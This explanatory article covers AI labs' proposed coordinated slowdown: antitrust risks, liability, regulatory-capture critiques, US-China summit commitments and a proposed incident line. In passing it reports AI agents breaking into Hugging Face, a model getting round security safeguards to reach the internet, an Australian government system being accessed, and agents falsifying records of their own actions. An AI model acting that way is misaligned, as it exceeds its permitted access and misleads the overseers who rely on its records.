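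The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A company that slows down alone faces no risk under Section 1, which applies only to agreements. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that a company can also admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors. Rivals can share technical information about threats fairly safely. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, although Just Security notes that Musk's company and all the smaller developers are not members.

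Joint safety standards are probably lawful if each company still decides its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic he thinks the companies created their own problem by asking for a slowdown, when they could have proposed common safety protocols and let slower releases follow. But AI companies could also agree not to exceed a shared safety standard. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

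An agreement is more legally doubtful if one company's test results can stop another company's work. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and other developers should pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. Felstead considers this defensible if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If the companies commit themselves to each other, he thinks a court could hold the agreement illegal per se.

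The commitments, inspections and penalties needed to enforce a pause are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. Companies that tried to raise *qP* above 1 by private contract would therefore be creating evidence against themselves. This is a good answer to Bessent, but only for joint limits.

Some lawyers think the antitrust danger is exaggerated. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as restraints that serve a legitimate collaboration. But the companies can't count on everyone agreeing with him. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) of coordinating a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,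 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public support for an essay is weak proof of an agreement, but the suit shows why Sacks's permission to go ahead did little to reassure the companies' lawyers.

### An exemption, guidance or a statute

In September Amodei suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers, and described a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversation. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption would go beyond letting engineers share safety information and permit the conduct that courts punish most severely.

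Competition officials from both parties were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, meaning that the combination would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the division under Biden, agreed that legitimate safety work needed no exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

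In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to its panel of antitrust specialists. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. *The Prompt* (2026), also from the Chamber, notes that the department and the FTC had begun rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, before Amodei's essay.

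A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, a procedure called a business review. Just Security warns that an answer often takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. Even a favorable answer would leave private plaintiffs free to sue. Congress could give firmer protection, for instance by copying the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, as an article in Lawfare proposed.

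Felstead considers a compulsory rule the cleanest solution. If a law required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. In June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon. Amodei's November principles take this approach, and most of what they contain would need no antitrust exemption. Hassabis suggested a new body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) instead favours a new government agency with its own experts and the power to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data.

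### The dispute over liability

Bessent's second complaint was that the laboratories wanted a liability waiver in return for slowing down. He told the House Financial Services Committee this on 15 September and urged Congress to refuse. He later mocked them for warning of a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield". The figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had said the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years was low, but put it at up to 10%.

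Bessent confused two kinds of legal protection. An antitrust waiver protects companies from lawsuits over their agreements with each other, while a liability exemption protects them from lawsuits by people their products injure. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* pointed out that Amodei's essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. But Bessent had some reason for his suspicion, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. In November, Amodei said that obeying a federal safety law should not protect a careless company from lawsuits, and since then he and Bessent have been closer on this point than their exchanges suggest.

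Bessent's own remedy is to make developers liable for what their models do. He said OpenAI's management, not the agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In the game above, liability is a penalty for racing carelessly, and it could work well for incidents of that size, where the victim can identify the company and measure the loss. It works much less well for a catastrophe. A company can't pay more than it owns, so damages beyond that point add no deterrence, and a court can award them only after the harm has happened. If the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's upper figure, liability alone isn't enough.

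### Safety or advantage?

Many critics see the campaign as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would put a newcomer out of business. Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, and Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he thinks it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf also thinks Anthropic would benefit from every part of Amodei's plan. If the government required every company to do the testing Anthropic already does, for example, Anthropic would have to change least.

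Karpf is most persuasive when he asks who would pay embedded evaluators, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he writes, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would sooner or later apply to join the company they were inspecting. If the industry paid them as much as its own staff, they would depend on it for their income. He compares this arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed. The METR and Redwood investigators took no payment for their work at OpenAI, which removes one conflict of interest, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access.

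Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and his September essay called on governments to require evaluators. Requiring evaluators by law and paying them with public money would address much of Karpf's objection.

Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei was trying to hang on to a "vanishing market lead" as Chinese models caught up. But a leader that slows down loses its lead faster unless its followers also slow down or can't get the chips to catch up, so Babic's charge applies more to Amodei's support for chip controls than to pacing. Amodei is open about his interest in keeping the lead. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. Alberto starts from the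 opposite premise, that China is too far behind to threaten that lead. In that case a slowdown would also suit Anthropic, because it would lose little by slowing down. Anthropic's market position is therefore not enough to establish its motive.

The timing also raised suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidentially for share offerings over the summer. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the laboratories financially, because each generation of models costs far more than the last and investors like to see a path to profit. Alberto observes that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to shape it, and that needing to please investors doesn't make him dishonest. The economist Alex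 Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture happens this way, because it usually takes years and happens in private, while the argument over AI is public and the public is wary of the industry.

### Costly steps taken alone

A step that a company interested only in profit would find too expensive is better evidence of sincerity. Delays without an agreement may qualify, because rivals are free to take advantage of them. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its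 models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Taking experienced people off the main product indefinitely is probably a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay.

The sacrifice still looks modest if Lifland is right that the training delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Amodei called the setbacks costly and said Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but the company had kept updating its top models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and 16% over the day, though other news may have contributed, because that day a broker began covering the company with a favourable rating and it joined an MSCI share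 index.

Critics in the safety movement remain unconvinced. Days before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had less choice than it appeared to have.

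January will be a harder test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. A long extension would cost much more than a six-week delay, and public shareholders would be watching. Anthropic's private requests are also informative. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress, and one of its main lobbyists then promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News. By the end of November Amodei was saying publicly that states should be free to go further. He may well believe it, but saying so before the leak would have been better evidence that he does.

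Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he has left regulators to decide where the frontier begins. Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair will depend largely on where they set that threshold. If it is high enough to exclude startups and most developers of open models, the rules will apply mainly to Anthropic and its largest rivals. A low threshold would protect Anthropic from newcomers, which is what its critics accuse it of seeking.

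## What have US-China summits agreed on AI?

By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both confirmed three main commitments their presidents had made on AI. Humans, not AI, will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and they will set up an incident line. Bessent's account is the only source for a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all major military decisions.

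### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials held one session, in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought AI safety specialists. China's foreign ministry led its side, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and others. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the talks, like earlier ones on climate, more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

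The session produced no joint plan. According to the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, Chinese officials argued that the United Nations should lead AI governance and objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. In August 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time" (Peng, 2024, *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*), but it never took place.

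Biden and Xi made the statement on nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, and both governments reported it. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the systems that inform that decision. A commander could still rely on AI to judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. The statement provides no way to verify compliance.

American and Chinese experts have since discussed the subject further in unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a round at which they built on the Lima statement and tried to settle what each side means by "loss of control". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same Tsinghua University centre, has proposed extending the commitment to other nuclear powers, including the United Kingdom, according to the newsletter AI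 Safety in China.

### Beijing, May 2026

At their first meeting of Trump's second term, in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Trump and Xi mainly discussed trade. They discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Beijing confirmed the main result on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants. Bessent had spoken more specifically of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups such as criminal hackers, but Guo did not mention one.

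Specialists on both sides had modest expectations. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, told DigiChina that the summit had been "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. A Tsinghua researcher in Beijing called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and recommended narrower work on evaluating the safety of models, practising for emergencies, agreeing on terms and communicating about incidents. American and Chinese officials later took up two of her suggestions. The September agreement included an incident line, and Bessent wanted to compare methods of testing models.

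The dialogue had no formal structure over the summer. In July, sources told Reuters that the two governments planned to hold AI talks in September, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the governments to try to agree on definitions of basic terms, such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The results they published in September did not include a definition of that term.

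### From New York to the White House

Bessent proposed the notification mechanism to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, then described it to reporters as a move from secrecy to transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an "incident line". He next wanted protocols identifying the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

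China's Commerce Ministry confirmed part of this on 24 September. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultation mechanism and would use the same mechanism for follow-up work, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Responsibility for the talks had thus moved from diplomats and security officials to economic officials, who meet more often. The New York meeting was the eighth round of trade consultations, whereas the diplomats never held a second session on AI. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Melanie Hart's test is whether China sends technical experts. It is unclear whether the new talks would meet it, because neither government has published a list of participants.

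Xi opened the White House summit on 24 September by saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The visit ended the next day, apparently without a formal AI agreement, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without one. Shortly before midnight in Washington, however, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which listed the dialogue and the incident line among the results.

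China published its own list of outcomes on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) places AI seventh of the eight items.

The American and Chinese texts are nearly identical on substance. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to establish a channel for incidents, so the channel did not yet exist. They differ slightly on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Neither text limits what developers in either country may build.

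The governments also use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" has been the US government's official replacement for "artificial intelligence" since 29 September. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The new term covers ordinary AI too, so it doesn't mean what Altman means by superintelligence. The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use it, but Beijing did not confirm this. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "AI".

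According to the last item on the Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The item does not mention AI, but officers might need a crisis channel if a runaway agent's intrusion looked like an attack by the other country's military.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship currently allows. He still sees some value in dialogue to help each government understand the risks and build confidence in the other, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

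### How the incident line would work

In the clearest description of the line's purpose, Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But no public statement specified which incidents would qualify, who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November.

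Experts disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

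If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to warn Beijing. Chan's probably would not have, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it could produce many alerts, each of which might reveal a weakness in an American or Chinese model. With a high threshold, officials may not call until the harm is done.

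The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The line Bessent describes suits accidents better, because a government that orders an attack has little reason to announce it.

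A government under false suspicion could still use the line to deny responsibility. Christopher LaRoche writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking on purpose. A telephone call might not be enough, because a real attacker could also deny it. The denial would be more convincing if it came with technical evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. But OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions in July, so even an honest government might not have reliable evidence to send.

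A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo thinks both countries need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments can agree on when to notify each other. The July incident supports his view, because American officials couldn't have told Beijing much until OpenAI worked out what had happened and informed them.

At least one such incident has already crossed a border. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records linked to individual patients. Australia is a close American ally, and a similar intrusion into a Chinese government system would probably cause much more alarm.

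Triolo expects the line to need dedicated technical experts, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or something equally critical, should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The staff would therefore need to know how to judge technical evidence and how to reach the president at short notice.

The two governments have said least about what would follow a warning. They would have to decide, for example, whether the country receiving it could ask for technical records and whether the country that sent it had to shut down the model. Triolo believes the line could remain useful when tension is high, but thinks its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

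The existing maritime talks between the American and Chinese militaries offer a possible model. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The incident line is narrow enough, but the wider dialogue could cover almost anything under "risks and benefits". The September texts also set no timetable beyond November.

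### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had listed neither subject in its summary of the September agreement. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

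Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips earlier that week. The presidents announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington had not yet published an account of the meeting when that article appeared.

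The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI. He said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. A fuller Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. In both versions, the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither version mentions military decisions.

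On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

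The first version would cover an armed drone choosing a single target. The last might not, because a general could order an operation and leave every later choice of target to autonomous weapons, and a human would still have been involved in the launch. Bessent also did not define "major". Even the narrowest version would go beyond the Lima statement by including operations with conventional weapons. But "involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons, since a person can be involved in a decision without having the final say.

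Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does little to confirm it, because Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, when neither government reported an agreement on military decisions. Chinese silence isn't a denial, since Xinhua's English version also left out Trump's remark on super intelligence, and in September Beijing took six days to confirm the incident line that Bessent had proposed in New York. For now, Bessent's statement is evidence that the presidents discussed the subject, and weaker evidence that China accepted a commitment.

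It is also unclear whether officials held the AI session planned for Shenzhen. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Neither version of the Chinese readout mentions a session, nor does Bessent in AsiaOne's report of his interview. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the Board of Trade, which the presidents had set up to negotiate tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The ministry had also publicised the New York talks on AI, so its apparent silence about a second round is some evidence that it did not take place.

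An informal exchange may still have taken place, because Bessent and He Lifeng both attended the presidents' meeting. The Korea Times had interpreted the "next exchange" in the White House fact sheet as the Trump-Xi meeting itself. If that is right, the two governments met their November deadline, but they may have exchanged no more than a few sentences about AI.

### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the summit of the G20 group of major economies in Miami in mid-December. The main business left over from Shenzhen is trade, as they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of the truce. Neither government appears to have announced any plans for AI at the meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks both sides may prefer to start with farm trade, where they can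 show results more easily than on AI or chip controls. The action plan promised in Shenzhen could give the AI dialogue a timetable, but the Chinese readout does not say when the plan will be ready or whether it will cover AI.

### The commitments so far

| Date and place | Commitment | Confirmed by | Put into operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Hold government talks on AI risks | Both governments | One session, in Geneva in May 2024; a second round agreed in August 2024 never took place |
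| November 2024, Lima | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | A statement of policy, with no means of verification |
| May 2026, Beijing | Hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments | China in May; both governments by September | First talks in New York on 20 September |
| May 2026, Beijing | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups | United States only | No published text; Bessent still wanted to start discussing protocols in September |
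| September 2026, Washington | A formal AI dialogue, with the next exchange "by" (US) or "in" (China) November | Both governments | No confirmed session since New York |
| September 2026, Washington | "Establish a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents | Both governments | No sign that it is working; threshold, staffing and response undefined |
| September 2026, Washington | Use the term "super intelligence" | United States; China "respects" the American wording | In American documents only |
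| November 2026, Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | United States only, through Bessent; Xi spoke of human control of AI in general | No published text or procedure |

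## Why did both governments reject a slowdown but agree to talk?

When the companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, both governments refused. American officials were afraid of losing their country's lead, and Chinese officials suspected an attempt to make that lead permanent. Exchanging warnings about accidents and criminals doesn't change who is ahead, so the two governments could agree to do that while they kept competing.

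### Washington's position

Trump answered Amodei's essay within two days, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a 14 September post quoted in TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. He added that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. When he telephoned Jensen Huang on stage, he told the audience that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

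Trump sounded more flexible after Democrats won the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 8 November, "I don't mind guardrails," but refused to accept rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He wrongly said China had no guardrails; it has regulated generative AI since 2023. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, replied that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump said the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had advised the head of one large AI company to prepare for prison.

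In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. In the same speech, quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. His statements leave room for American rules that his own government controls, but very little for international rules or any rule that would slow American companies.

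Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was in the lead, and he doubted that the talks would happen if China were equally far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also thought the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He said the United States would build its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world" (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

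Bessent thinks a slowdown would erode the American lead that makes talks possible. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. But if talks depend on an American lead and that lead is shrinking, his argument is also a reason to settle the important questions soon. He has not drawn that conclusion in public.

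### Beijing's position

China's foreign ministry replied to the companies on the same day as Trump. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not accept a slowdown, but he also did not say whether developers were moving too fast. Forlini treats his reply as a rejection of a slowdown. Reporters had asked him about an essay that also called for keeping advanced chips out of China, and his complaint about confrontation best fits that part of the essay.

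The state press was blunter. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, so the editorial is good evidence of what officials want the public to hear, though it doesn't bind them in negotiations. George Chen of The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and does not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

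At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A government can do all of that while its companies develop models as fast as they can. Xi titled the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Chinese officials regularly treat equal access as part of good governance. In June, a Chinese spokeswoman said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). By that standard, a plan that denies China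 chips is unfair however much it improves safety.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thinks Chinese leaders also see less to fear. He was surprised that Beijing let companies publish such powerful models and attributed this mostly to "strategic blindness" about extreme risks, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He may be right about extinction, which Chinese officials rarely mention in public, but their anxiety about Mythos suggests they take AI hacking seriously.

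China might also lose less from a slowdown in frontier AI than its officials imply. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's strategy prioritizes using AI in factories, and that its advantage was never in building the largest model, according to Asia Times (2026). Factories could keep adopting existing models during a slowdown. If Zhu describes the strategy correctly, Beijing probably objects mainly to the terms Americans have proposed for slowing down.

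### What each side means by safety

The two governments agree most about dangers that neither could benefit from. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 about terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks using AI, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. Chen says neither country wants to see, for example, attacks on the global financial system or critical infrastructure. Both sides also worry about uncontrolled agents. Michael Jinghan Zeng, a professor at City University of Hong Kong, told AFP that Chinese and American officials share a concern that the race could lead to an "out of control" scenario, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in May.

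Both governments want to keep powerful models from criminals, but their policies work against that aim. Chinese developers publish the weights of powerful models. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told Congress on 15 September he wanted more open models so that the big laboratories could not dominate the market and its rules. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers examined Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 in July, it helped them develop attacks on software without refusing. To keep such models from criminals, a protocol would have to restrict the publication of weights, which neither government has proposed.

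Their ideas of safety differ more over political content. According to Mint, American discussion has centred on models that escape human control, autonomous weapons and tools that could help someone build a weapon. China's 2023 rules also cover what models say about politics, requiring generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding content that incites subversion of the state. If the two governments agreed to test models for "harmful content", a Chinese tester could fail a model for criticising the Communist Party, and no American official could accept that as a safety finding.

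Paul Triolo told Forlini that the two countries still lacked a basic understanding on the role of government, which models to test and how to test them. The role of government is hard to agree on because Xi can order a company to stop, while Trump prefers to leave companies alone and threaten prosecution. The choice of models matters because any rule would favour someone. For example, a rule that covers only models above a certain amount of training compute might miss Chinese models that reach similar abilities with less.

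The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. Anyone with enough hardware can test a model whose weights are public, so the American and British institutes needed no agreement with Beijing to publish their assessment of Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Chinese testers can't examine Mythos without Anthropic's permission, which it has refused. An agreement to test each other's best models would therefore require a much larger concession from the American side.

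### How far the United States could slow down alone

In a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that if China doesn't join a slowdown, the United States can slow down only by the amount of its lead.

A simple sum shows why. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, so that a rival working at normal speed would need *L* months to reach the leader's present level. The leader then slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed while the rival continues as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, and the rival catches up after

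*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*) months.

If the leader is eight months ahead and slows to half speed, its rival catches up in 8 / 0.5 = 16 months. At three-quarters speed this takes 32 months, and if the leader stops completely it takes eight. In each case the leader has fallen eight months behind its original schedule by then, so slowing more gently spreads the extra time for safety work over a longer period without adding to it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than an eight-month lead can provide.

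The sum assumes that the rival's speed has nothing to do with the leader's. A rival that relies on distillation needs the leader to keep producing better models to copy. Let *a* be the share of the rival's progress that it would make by itself, and suppose the rest slows down with the leader. The rival's speed is then *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and it catches up after

*t* = *L* / (*a*(1 − *s*)) months.

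A leader that is eight months ahead and slows to half speed would keep its lead for 32 months if half of the rival's progress depends on the leader's. It would gain 16 months for safety work, compared with eight if the rival progressed independently. A rival that could only copy the leader would never overtake it.

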